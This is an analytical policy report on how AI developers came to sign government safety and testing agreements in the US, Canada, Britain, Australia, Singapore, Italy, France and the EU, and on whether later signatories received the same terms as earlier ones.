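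Mark Zuckerberg's signature on the September accord is also weak evidence that Meta had a CAISI agreement. The accord's signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, even though Microsoft had an agreement with CAISI, so a company could have either one without the other.

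Meta's next flagship models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, came out in October. The company couldn't rule out that they would pose a high risk of chemical or biological misuse without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). It rated the risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. CAISI's testers could check this kind of judgement, but Meta's own assessment doesn't establish whether they had the chance to.

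Meta's case therefore partly supports the view that agreements spread. Being the last major developer without an agreement probably made it harder for Meta to refuse, but it did not announce its intention to sign until officials had pressed it directly.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

At least five explanations could account for what the rivals did, and they predict different things.

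| Explanation | What it predicts for the 20-month gap | What it predicts for spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The example of OpenAI and Anthropic | Rivals sign within months, probably one at a time | Nothing special |
| Alarm over Mythos | Few signatures until a model frightens officials | Several signatures soon after April |
| The threat of a mandatory order | Few signatures while a mandate looks unlikely | Signatures once companies learn of the plan, and less interest if it weakens |
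| The hope of government business | Companies that sell to the government sign early | A cluster only if signing has become more useful for winning contracts |
| The change of administration | Companies wait until CAISI's future is clear | Nothing special, since CAISI had a clear role by July 2025 |

The first signatories' example does not explain the timing well. Google, Microsoft and xAI knew in August 2024 that two competitors had signed, and a company worried about looking irresponsible could have followed that autumn. The 2024 agreements may still have served as a template. But CAISI renegotiated those agreements too, so all five companies may have accepted a new standard text, in which case OpenAI and Anthropic were adapting to changed government policy as well as setting an example.

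The change of administration helps explain part of the gap. For some months after January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute was at risk of disappearing or changing its purpose, so developers had little reason to negotiate with it. But this does not explain why nobody else signed in the nearly five months before Trump took office, when the institute was announcing its plans to work with the industry, or why more than nine months passed between the Action Plan and the three new agreements.

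Alarm over Mythos fits both the long wait and the sudden cluster of agreements. Mythos could find vulnerabilities better than officials had expected, and they had to assume that other companies would soon build something similar, so they had good reason to ask every leading developer for access. The government's later behaviour supports this explanation, because the source who explained the restrictions on GPT-5.6 used Mythos as the standard for comparison.

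The new agreements cover classified testing, which can't be simple to arrange, yet less than five weeks passed between the start of April and the May announcement. Talks may well have started earlier. If so, Mythos sped them up, and the companies might have signed later in the year without it.

The threat of an order could have influenced the agreements even though the press reported it only one day before them, because some companies knew about it earlier. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had been working with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, so its involvement began around 21 April. If Google, Microsoft and xAI were having similar conversations, they had about two weeks to decide that a voluntary agreement was better than waiting for something stricter. They may also have hoped that signing would persuade the White House to keep the review voluntary.

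Fear of mandatory review alone does not easily explain what Meta did next. Trump delayed the order and then signed a version that explicitly ruled out licensing, so Meta had less reason to fear a mandate in late June than in early May, but it still said it would sign an agreement. By then, the export controls on Anthropic had shown that the government could act against a company without new rules. Meta may have worried less about a formal mandate than about being on bad terms with officials.

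The influence of Mythos is also hard to separate from that of the threatened order, because concern about the model led to the plan for the order. A company that signed to avoid mandatory review would have been reacting indirectly to Mythos.

Government business is the least convincing explanation for the timing. Google and Microsoft were already selling to the government in 2024, so the hope of contracts can't by itself explain why they waited until 2026. On 4 May, Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies for classified uses of AI. The dates suggest a link to the CAISI agreements, but Oracle was one of the eight and NIST had never announced a CAISI agreement with it, so the Pentagon evidently didn't require one from every supplier.

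Anthropic's experience should also have discouraged any company that hoped to win contracts by signing. Anthropic had worked with the government's testers since 2024, yet in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen limits on military uses of its models. A judge later blocked parts of the designation, and the government appealed. All of this happened before NIST announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Those companies may still have wanted the government's goodwill, but they had little evidence that a testing agreement would secure it.

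Most likely, Mythos alarmed officials, who then sought access from the remaining developers while preparing an order that made refusal look unwise. The 2024 agreements probably helped CAISI move quickly, but they don't seem to have been enough to persuade the rivals to sign.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the date each company began negotiating. If Google first approached CAISI in autumn 2024, the early signatories' example would look much more important, and the delay might be due to lawyers or the change of government. If CAISI contacted all three companies in April 2026, the case for Mythos as the cause would be very strong.

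Dated drafts would help to separate the effect of Mythos from that of the threatened order. A draft from early April would come from before Anthropic began helping to shape the order. Later changes, such as offers of longer access or more testing of cyber capabilities, could show whether the companies were trying to satisfy officials who wanted mandatory review. The drafts would also show how much of the 2024 text survived.

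Officials' emails to Meta may be the best existing evidence. If the officials mentioned that five competitors had signed, the earlier agreements were putting direct pressure on Meta. If they mentioned the order, contracts or what had just happened to Anthropic, Meta was responding at least partly to the government's power. The emails could contain all of these, but what the officials put first and what they emphasized would still be informative.

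A developer could also explain its decision. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing builds trust and helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Those are sensible reasons to test a model, but they also applied in 2024, so they don't explain why Microsoft signed in 2026 and not earlier, or whether it would have signed if OpenAI and Anthropic never had.

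## Did rivals follow in other countries?

In Britain, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the government about five months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind signed one about five months after OpenAI. In Canada, OpenAI made a series of safety promises to the government in early 2026, after a mass shooting, but by December no other developer appeared to have matched them. Australia, Singapore and Italy have also made deals with single developers, but those deals are too recent or too unusual to show much about how rivals respond.

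### Canada and OpenAI

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them children, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after an automated system flagged it and human reviewers examined it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that OpenAI had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that would have made it call the police. Some employees had disagreed and urged the company to call the police, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. After Van Rootselaar's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

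OpenAI had broken no enforceable duty, because Canadian companies decided for themselves whether to report such users. But its conduct after the shooting made ministers angrier. The day after the killings, OpenAI met an official from British Columbia to discuss opening an office in Canada, and did not mention that it might have evidence. *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (Global News, 2026) quotes the province's statement about the meeting.

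Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February. He and three other ministers had expected new safety measures and were disappointed. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI sent its letter two days after the meeting. On 4 March, Solomon spoke to Sam Altman by video and announced a longer list of promises.

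| Promise | OpenAI's letter, 26 February | Solomon's account, 4 March |
|---|---|---|
| A direct contact point for the police | Yes | Yes, with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) |
| Local sources of help for users in distress | Yes | Yes |
| Better detection of banned users who return | Yes | Yes, with a report on the new systems |
| A role for Canadian experts | Help with the criteria for calling the police | OpenAI will assess how to include them in reviewing high-risk cases |
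| A review of accounts flagged in the past | No | Yes |
| Scrutiny by the Canadian AI Safety Institute | No | Solomon will ask the institute to examine the company's model |

Most of the list was already in the letter. The review of past accounts was probably the most important addition, because it could uncover other dangerous users whom OpenAI had banned without telling anyone. Solomon said that Altman had confirmed the review and that OpenAI would promptly report any missed cases to the RCMP, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told BetaKit that the company was strengthening its criteria for calling the police, but did not specifically confirm the review (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

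This arrangement is looser than an MOU. The public has a letter from one side and a minister's summary from the other, but no text that both signed. If OpenAI never carried out the review, it could argue that it never promised one.

The institute's access was also less certain than it first appeared. On 10 April, Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). He had told the company that it must "protect our children or the hammer comes down". But on 30 April he said the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", including sensitive information about algorithms, as Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* reported.

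The institute does not appear to have published its report since. It may have advised Solomon privately, as he first said he would ask it to do. On 8 July the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute did publish a blog post on what information AI evaluators should share.

### What Canada asked of OpenAI's rivals

Almost from the start, on 21 February, Solomon said he was seeking answers from OpenAI "and other" AI platforms. A few days later he acknowledged that the government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about when they call the police, but said it intended to, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

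Solomon met Anthropic's senior leaders on 14 April. He told senators the same day that he had asked Anthropic the same questions he had asked OpenAI, about protecting children, safety protocols and how the company escalates a dangerous case, according to the Senate of Canada's transcript. His office called the discussions "constructive" and "ongoing" in Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026). The office announced no commitments from Anthropic.

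Canada was in a weaker position with Anthropic than with OpenAI because it wanted access to Anthropic's best model, Mythos. A minister who is asking a company for access is less likely to threaten it in public. Anthropic had announced Mythos a week earlier, and the first senator to question Solomon asked whether Canadian agencies could use it to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. Solomon praised the company for giving the model to defenders first. On 2 June he confirmed that the government had joined Project Glasswing and could use Mythos, as Global News (2026) reported.

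Solomon may have gone on to question Google, Meta or xAI, but neither he nor the companies seem to have announced a result. He hadn't named Cohere, Canada's largest developer of language models, among the companies he planned to see. Cohere sells mostly to businesses, so it handles fewer private conversations with troubled teenagers. It had also been working with the government before the shooting. In June 2025 it announced a partnership that included research with the Canadian institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. Two months later it signed an MOU, which the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) presented as a way to bring AI into the public service and help Canada export it.

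OpenAI had offered to help bring in other developers, proposing in its letter that the government gather the industry to agree on good practice for calling the police. Canada could also have added a term on dangerous users to its voluntary code on AI safety, which 48 organisations had signed, including Cohere and IBM. Either step would have let a rival make the same promises without appearing to share the blame for Tumbler Ridge.

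In December 2026 there was still no sign of a common practice. On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies, citing the Canadian shooting among other cases. According to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, they wanted human reviewers to check high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also complained that OpenAI itself still had no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to harm someone.

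Rivals had good reasons not to volunteer. Van Rootselaar had used ChatGPT, so the public blamed OpenAI, and a company that copied OpenAI's promises might have drawn attention to its own past decisions. Reporting users also reduces their privacy. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference between email and a chatbot. The technology commentator Amber Mac disagreed because chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. A developer that agreed with Geist could reasonably have decided to wait for Parliament to settle the question.

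### From one company's promises to a bill

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, asked for a national threshold for reporting users who were planning violence, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. Every AI company would have to report a user above that threshold or face consequences, rather than rely on its own judgement.

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June, and it covers AI chatbots as well as social media. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and be open about their thresholds for reporting a user in a crisis, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). The public could then compare OpenAI's threshold with Google's. But the department's summary includes no common threshold for all companies, so Eby may not get the one he asked for.

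A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would enforce the law and could fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide revenue. The law would apply only to services with more than a certain number of users, and Mondaq's *Bill C-34* notes that the government has not yet set that number.

OpenAI's voluntary promises may have delayed the bill slightly, but they did not persuade the government to give up on a law. On 30 April Solomon was still arguing that the government had to see what OpenAI provided before it could regulate, and ministers had not decided whether the planned law on online harms would cover chatbots. Six weeks later they introduced a bill that did. The Tumbler Ridge shooting explains the bill better than the deal with OpenAI does. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, was still citing the shooting when he defended the bill in committee that autumn.

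The bill was not yet law in early December. A House of Commons committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and the bill would then have to pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate. The government has a majority in the House. Most of the argument so far has been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

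Even after the bill passes, companies may wait a long time for rules. The regulator is likely to take 18 months to set up, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. If Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027, it might not be ready until late 2028. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticised the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations.

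The bill gives OpenAI's rivals less reason to make a voluntary deal. A company that matched OpenAI's promises now would still have to follow the law later, and the regulator might want something different. The company would also gain little political credit, since OpenAI's promises had not spared OpenAI from the bill.

Lawsuits may put more pressure on rivals than the deal does. Families affected by the shooting have sued OpenAI in California, and in July the province was preparing its own case, according to Digital Journal's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). Google or Meta could respond by calling the police more often, without speaking to Solomon. The change would then spread between companies without appearing in a list of signed agreements.

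### The order of signatories in Britain

Britain began with a promise from many companies. By April 2024 it had secured commitments from eight developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, to provide access to their technology for testing, as Hemmadi (2024), in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests*, reported. The individual agreements came later:

- Anthropic signed with DSIT in February 2025.
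- Cohere announced a partnership with the government in June 2025, on the same day as its Canadian one.
- OpenAI signed with DSIT in July 2025.
- Google DeepMind signed with DSIT in December 2025.
- Microsoft announced its partnership with UK AISI in May 2026.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed memoranda with DSIT within a year of Anthropic, which at first glance looks like a race to the top. The three memoranda share a title apart from the company's name, so officials were probably working from a template.

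But the companies may have been responding to the government more than to each other. Leaving Cohere aside, the British agreements came about five months apart, which could be how long officials needed to work through a list of the leading developers. The MOUs were also mostly about business, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the same kind of relationship with British ministries that Anthropic had.

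OpenAI and Google had agreed to testing in the earlier joint promise, well before Anthropic signed its MOU, so they weren't following Anthropic when they let British testers in. If Anthropic did influence them, it was more likely by signing a broad partnership with the government.

Meta was one of the eight companies that promised access, but neither Meta nor xAI is among the later signatories. Either company may still allow British testing.

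### Australia and Singapore

Australia's deal with Anthropic grew out of its National AI Plan, in which the government had already committed to making arrangements with leading AI and technology companies to build up the country's capabilities, attract investment and improve safety. Anthropic had its own reasons to sign. It was about to open an office in Sydney, and according to the Australian Government, Australians use Claude more per person than people in most other countries.

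Officials had intended to approach other companies from the beginning, which makes it harder to credit Anthropic with any later signature. That would be true even if OpenAI or Google signed by 1 April 2027, within a year of Anthropic.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed an MOU with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. The two will develop ways to test AI models, including their safety in different languages, and will exchange information on good practice. They will also explore how Singapore could get access to frontier models for testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*).

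Lee linked the MOU to worldwide concern about Mythos. IMDA conceded that Microsoft isn't a leading developer like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Microsoft has its own models and also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service, so an agreement with it could help Singapore learn to test several companies' products at once. IMDA would still need a rival's permission to see its model before release.

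Microsoft had announced its American and British agreements on 5 May, so it made three deals in under six weeks. Its agreements spread between countries faster than agreements spread from a first company to a second within any one country. But when the same company signs with more governments, no additional developer comes under scrutiny.

### Italy's binding commitments

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer protection law, investigated whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. DeepSeek offered to improve its warnings, and the authority made the offer binding and closed the case.

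Binding commitments of this kind begin with a suspected breach of the law. The company proposes a remedy, which it must carry out if the authority accepts it. The authority usually doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. If the company breaks the commitment, the authority can fine it and reopen the investigation. An Australian minister who thought Anthropic had ignored its MOU could complain or end the relationship, but could not fine the company for it.

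The commitments are much narrower than a testing agreement. They concern what DeepSeek tells its users, and a better warning doesn't make the chatbot more accurate. A rival can't ask to sign similar commitments, because the authority has to open a case against it first. A second set of commitments would therefore mainly show that the authority had investigated another company. The lack of one wouldn't prove that DeepSeek's case had no influence, because a rival could rewrite its own warnings at little expense to avoid a case.

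### Comparing the cases

The table compares these five countries with the United States. "Unclear" means the evidence does not settle whether another developer made a similar deal.

| Country and first developer | What prompted the deal | What the government could threaten | Second developer within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | A new testing institute looking for access | Little at the time | No; the next three came after about 20 months |
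| Britain: Anthropic, February 2025 | Plans for economic growth and better public services | Little; UK AISI can't compel access | Yes; OpenAI after about five months |
| Canada: OpenAI, March 2026 | A mass shooting by a user whom OpenAI had banned | A new law, which ministers openly threatened | None apparent by December 2026; the year ends in March 2027 |
| Australia: Anthropic, April 2026 | The National AI Plan | No threat attached to the deal | Unclear; the year ends in April 2027 |
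| Singapore: Microsoft, June 2026 | Concern about Mythos | No threat reported | Unclear; the year ends in June 2027 |
| Italy: DeepSeek | A consumer protection investigation | Fines | Unclear |

Six cases is a very small number, and only the American and British ones have a known result after a full year. Only one of those two countries had a second signatory in that time. Canada has no second signatory yet, but three months of its first year remain.

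British officials signed with one developer after another without threatening any of them, while Canadian ministers publicly threatened to legislate and got promises from one company. This is the opposite of what we would expect if threats were the main reason developers made agreements. What each deal required of developers may be a better explanation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's British MOUs required no new access to models and came with the prospect of government work. To match OpenAI in Canada, a rival would have had to reconsider when it reports its own customers to the police.

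It may also matter whether an event implicates one company or the whole industry. Tumbler Ridge was a scandal about OpenAI, and its competitors could distance themselves from it. Mythos made officials worry about every leading developer, and several companies made agreements in the following months. This explanation fits the cases, but with only six of them, it would be easy to find another that fits equally well.

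The count also depends on what qualifies as a deal. If Cohere's June 2025 partnership was Canada's first, then a rival did follow, because OpenAI made its own deal within nine months. But OpenAI was reacting to a shooting, and there is no reason to think Cohere's research partnership influenced it. Canada could also count because it joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing three months after its deal with OpenAI. But Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries at the time, so it is very unlikely that it was copying OpenAI.

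The cases are also not independent of each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each appear in more than one country, and concern about Mythos was behind both the Singaporean MOU and the American agreements of May 2026. The record probably overstates how often one agreement leads to another, because governments like to announce a signature but rarely announce that a company turned them down. If nobody follows OpenAI in Canada by March 2027, a second developer will have followed the first within a year in one country out of three. If Google makes a promise there before then, the count will be two out of three.

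## Do later signatories get the same terms?

By May 2026, five American developers had agreements with CAISI. The terms were probably similar, because CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements by the time it announced the other three. But the texts are secret, and within two months the government was making separate demands of Anthropic and OpenAI. Since August, the White House and several other governments have turned to common texts that many developers can accept at once.

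### How a later signatory's terms come about

A developer that signs late might ask for the same terms as the first. Or the government might write a template, offer it to everyone and revise its older agreements to match. Companies might also bargain separately, and a developer whose models officials badly want to see could then get easier terms than one whose models they don't need to see.

If two agreements match, the second company may have asked for the first one's terms, or officials may have refused to discuss anything else. It can be hard to tell from outside which happened, because only the drafts would show who proposed the wording.

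Some business contracts keep terms equal through a most-favoured-customer clause, which works like the most-favoured-nation clause in a trade treaty. The seller must give the buyer any discount it later gives another customer. In a safety agreement, the government would be in the seller's position. If it accepted weaker commitments from a later signatory, it would have to relax the earlier signatories' commitments to match.

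Such a clause would make it safer to sign early but harder for a holdout to bargain. Suppose two companies give testers 30 days with each new model, and a third will sign only if it can give 10. Without the clause, the government gains 10 days with the third company's models. With it, the first two could also cut their access to 10 days, so the government would gain 10 days but lose 40, and would probably turn the third company down.

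A company could use the clause only if it knew what its rivals had agreed to, and the present secrecy would make that difficult to find out. None of the published memoranda contains such a clause, though Australia's has a different clause, on equal treatment.

### The renegotiated American agreements

The best evidence that terms are converging is that CAISI revised its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as signing new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST described all the agreements together, without attributing any term to a particular company.

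This looks more like the government using a template than rivals asking for the first signatories' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first but didn't get to keep their original deal. They may still have an advantage under the new terms because they have worked with the testers since 2024.

A press release would probably describe the agreements together even if they differed in important ways. Microsoft has written about developing datasets and testing workflows with CAISI. Neither is in NIST's summary, so this could be a term that only Microsoft has. One company may have promised access a month before release and another a week. The agreements may also differ on other undisclosed terms, such as how long CAISI can keep a model, and there could be side letters.

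Even if the five texts were identical in May, the companies' obligations soon differed. Anthropic promised extra access and support after the export controls in June, and OpenAI let officials approve the first customers for GPT-5.6. No other developer announced accepting either condition. The government seems to have added these demands because of its views on particular models.

Shortly before the White House meeting on 4 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it used to judge models and questioned its reasons for restricting Anthropic's exports. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the senators wanted clear rules rather than ad hoc instructions that kept changing.

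Britain's experience also shows that agreements based on a template can still differ. Google DeepMind was the last of the three developers to sign with DSIT and made the firmest safety promise, so signing last didn't get it an easier deal.

### OpenAI's request to the Pentagon

OpenAI made the clearest request for equal terms, though it was about the military's use of AI rather than safety testing. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, with that dispute unresolved, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems.

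OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, confirms that the company asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI developers. OpenAI also asked the government to try to settle its differences with Anthropic. It did not report how the Pentagon answered.

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", with some limits. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. They run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI keeps control of its safety systems, and OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved. On 2 March the company announced that it had added wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

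Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, wrote on X that xAI had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes him describing contracts that refer to existing law and include "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms".

If Lewin is right, the Pentagon offered one formula to at least three developers. But the mechanisms each company agrees with the Pentagon could easily differ. OpenAI considers its own mechanisms unusually strong, and wrote that other developers had reduced or removed their safeguards for national security work. Lewin's remarks don't show whether xAI also keeps control of its safety systems or runs its models only in the cloud. It is also unclear whether xAI later got the wording of 2 March, or whether all eight companies with classified agreements in May had accepted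 OpenAI's terms.

The Pentagon was acting as a customer in this dispute rather than as a regulator. It wanted as few limits as possible on how it could use the service it was buying, whereas CAISI's testers want to find out what a model can do. OpenAI was therefore asking for its competitors to be able to sell to the military on the same conditions, which is weak evidence of whether a testing institute would give them equal terms.

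The request also suited OpenAI. If its competitors accepted the same contract, critics would find it harder to accuse OpenAI of undercutting Anthropic. If the Pentagon ignored the request, OpenAI lost nothing.

The Pentagon has more power than most customers. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure it had never applied to an American company before, according to Gold (2026), in *White House to meet with top AI companies*. The designation barred the military and organisations working with it from using Anthropic's products. While the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the designation in court, the White House was working with Anthropic on the June 2026 order and the company's latest models. A developer's terms with one part of the government are therefore a poor guide to its terms with another.

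### The August framework

The framework that officials presented on 4 August 2026 was meant to give developers a common procedure for the voluntary review. The day before, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that he hoped for "defined criteria, timelines, and a process" for releasing models safely and quickly, but companies got only some of this.

Nolan writes that the framework reportedly covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A source familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly wanted versions nearly ready to launch, not early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). A group of officials from across the administration would run the review.

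During that time, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who used it and limits on access for the developer's own employees. These conditions could seriously burden a company that wants to use its newest model internally before selling it.

The review leaves out open-weight models for now and would apparently exempt cheaper products too. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that officials would examine only American developers' top products. Semafor's columnist defended the secrecy around the review by arguing that the government didn't yet have a proper method to hide. If so, officials are probably still working out the tests from one model to the next, and two companies could follow the same procedure but face quite different reviews.

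It is also unclear how firmly the companies accepted the procedure. Nolan reported that those at the meeting agreed to it, while 高 reported that they were still discussing whether to meet again to settle the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that wasn't there had a harder decision, because it would have to choose whether to take part without knowing the terms.

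Outsiders can't check whether officials treat the participants equally. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Without similar information from the other developers, outsiders can't tell whether Astra was reviewed for more or less time than their models.

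### The September accord and its deadlines

The September accord is public, unlike the August framework. Baker Botts summarised the accord's four layers of control. Reuters reported that members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories on 3 December 2026 and agreed dates for each layer.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
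|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
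| Board committee | Review the audit reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates are the same for all six signatories, so in January the public should be able to compare them on at least a few points, such as whether they have hired an auditor. The quality of the audits will be harder to compare because the signatories have neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could meet the deadline with a demanding auditor and another with a lenient one.

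The companies promised in September to meet regularly and set standards, which might reduce these differences. But the White House's December statement referred to "minimum internal standards", which leaves unclear whether all six will use the same minimum or each will write its own.

The four layers also require more new work from some developers than from others. The companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A developer that already has a safety team and an outside auditor could comply mostly by continuing its current practices.

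### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 France brought together about 50 participants, including political leaders, AI executives and researchers, for a meeting that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) takes its full list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

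Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia are not on the list. The United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary attended the meeting. Britain also took part but is not on the list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the governments that endorsed the call, but the Canadian list does not include it. New signatories can still join.

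The call isn't binding. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (ABC Color, 2026) gives the fullest account of its promises. Developers of advanced models agreed to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. They also promised stronger internal oversight and ways to shut their systems down.

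The signatories plan to publish evaluation results, except for sensitive details, in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. If they do, a small developer could see how testers had treated OpenAI's models and ask for the same treatment. The August framework has no publicly known equivalent.

The ten companies are very different. OpenAI runs some of the world's most capable closed models, while Hugging Face hosts open-weight models made by others. The call therefore gives each participant responsibilities that fit its role. That is sensible, but it also allows a company to sign the same text as its rivals and disagree with them about which parts apply to it.

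### The European code of practice

The European Union also offers developers a common text, but this one is backed by a law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law, among other duties. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that gives developers one way to meet these requirements. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models that pose a systemic risk, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses one.

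Developers commented on drafts of the code, but none could negotiate a private version. Each could accept all of it, part of it or none. Most large developers accepted all three chapters, while xAI accepted one and Meta refused. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

A company that refuses the code still has to obey the law. Meta must show in some other way that it complies, and xAI must do the same on transparency and copyright. The Commission has told signatories to expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, and has warned non-signatories that they may receive more requests for information.

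Refusing to sign the code seems to have harmed Meta little so far. The Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not appear to have fined Meta as of early December. It can fine a company only for breaking the law, whether or not the company signed the code.

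The table shows which developers have accepted the main American, French and European texts. For CAISI, it lists publicly announced agreements.

| Developer | CAISI agreement | September accord | Paris call | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Safety and security chapter only |
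| Meta | Not confirmed | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | None announced | No | Yes | Yes |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted all of the texts. They were also the first to sign with the US AI Safety Institute, so they may be more willing than their rivals to sign safety texts. Companies that accept the same text get the same terms, but their overall obligations differ because they have accepted different combinations of texts.

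### Equal terms and unequal burdens

The same terms can be much harder for one developer to meet than for another. Suppose every company has to wait 30 days before releasing a model. A large developer can keep selling its older models in the meantime. A start-up with no other product, $60 million in the bank and costs of $10 million a month would use up a sixth of its money while it waited. The start-up would also find it harder to spare engineers to help the testers.

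Large closed developers also face burdens. If officials limit employees' access to a model during the review, a company that relies on its newest model to write code and run experiments loses the most. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argued that a voluntary framework for closed models only "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of firms, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

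A delay does less competitive harm if every developer has to accept it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wait 30 days, the review doesn't put any of them behind the others. But a developer of open-weight models could release a competing product immediately.

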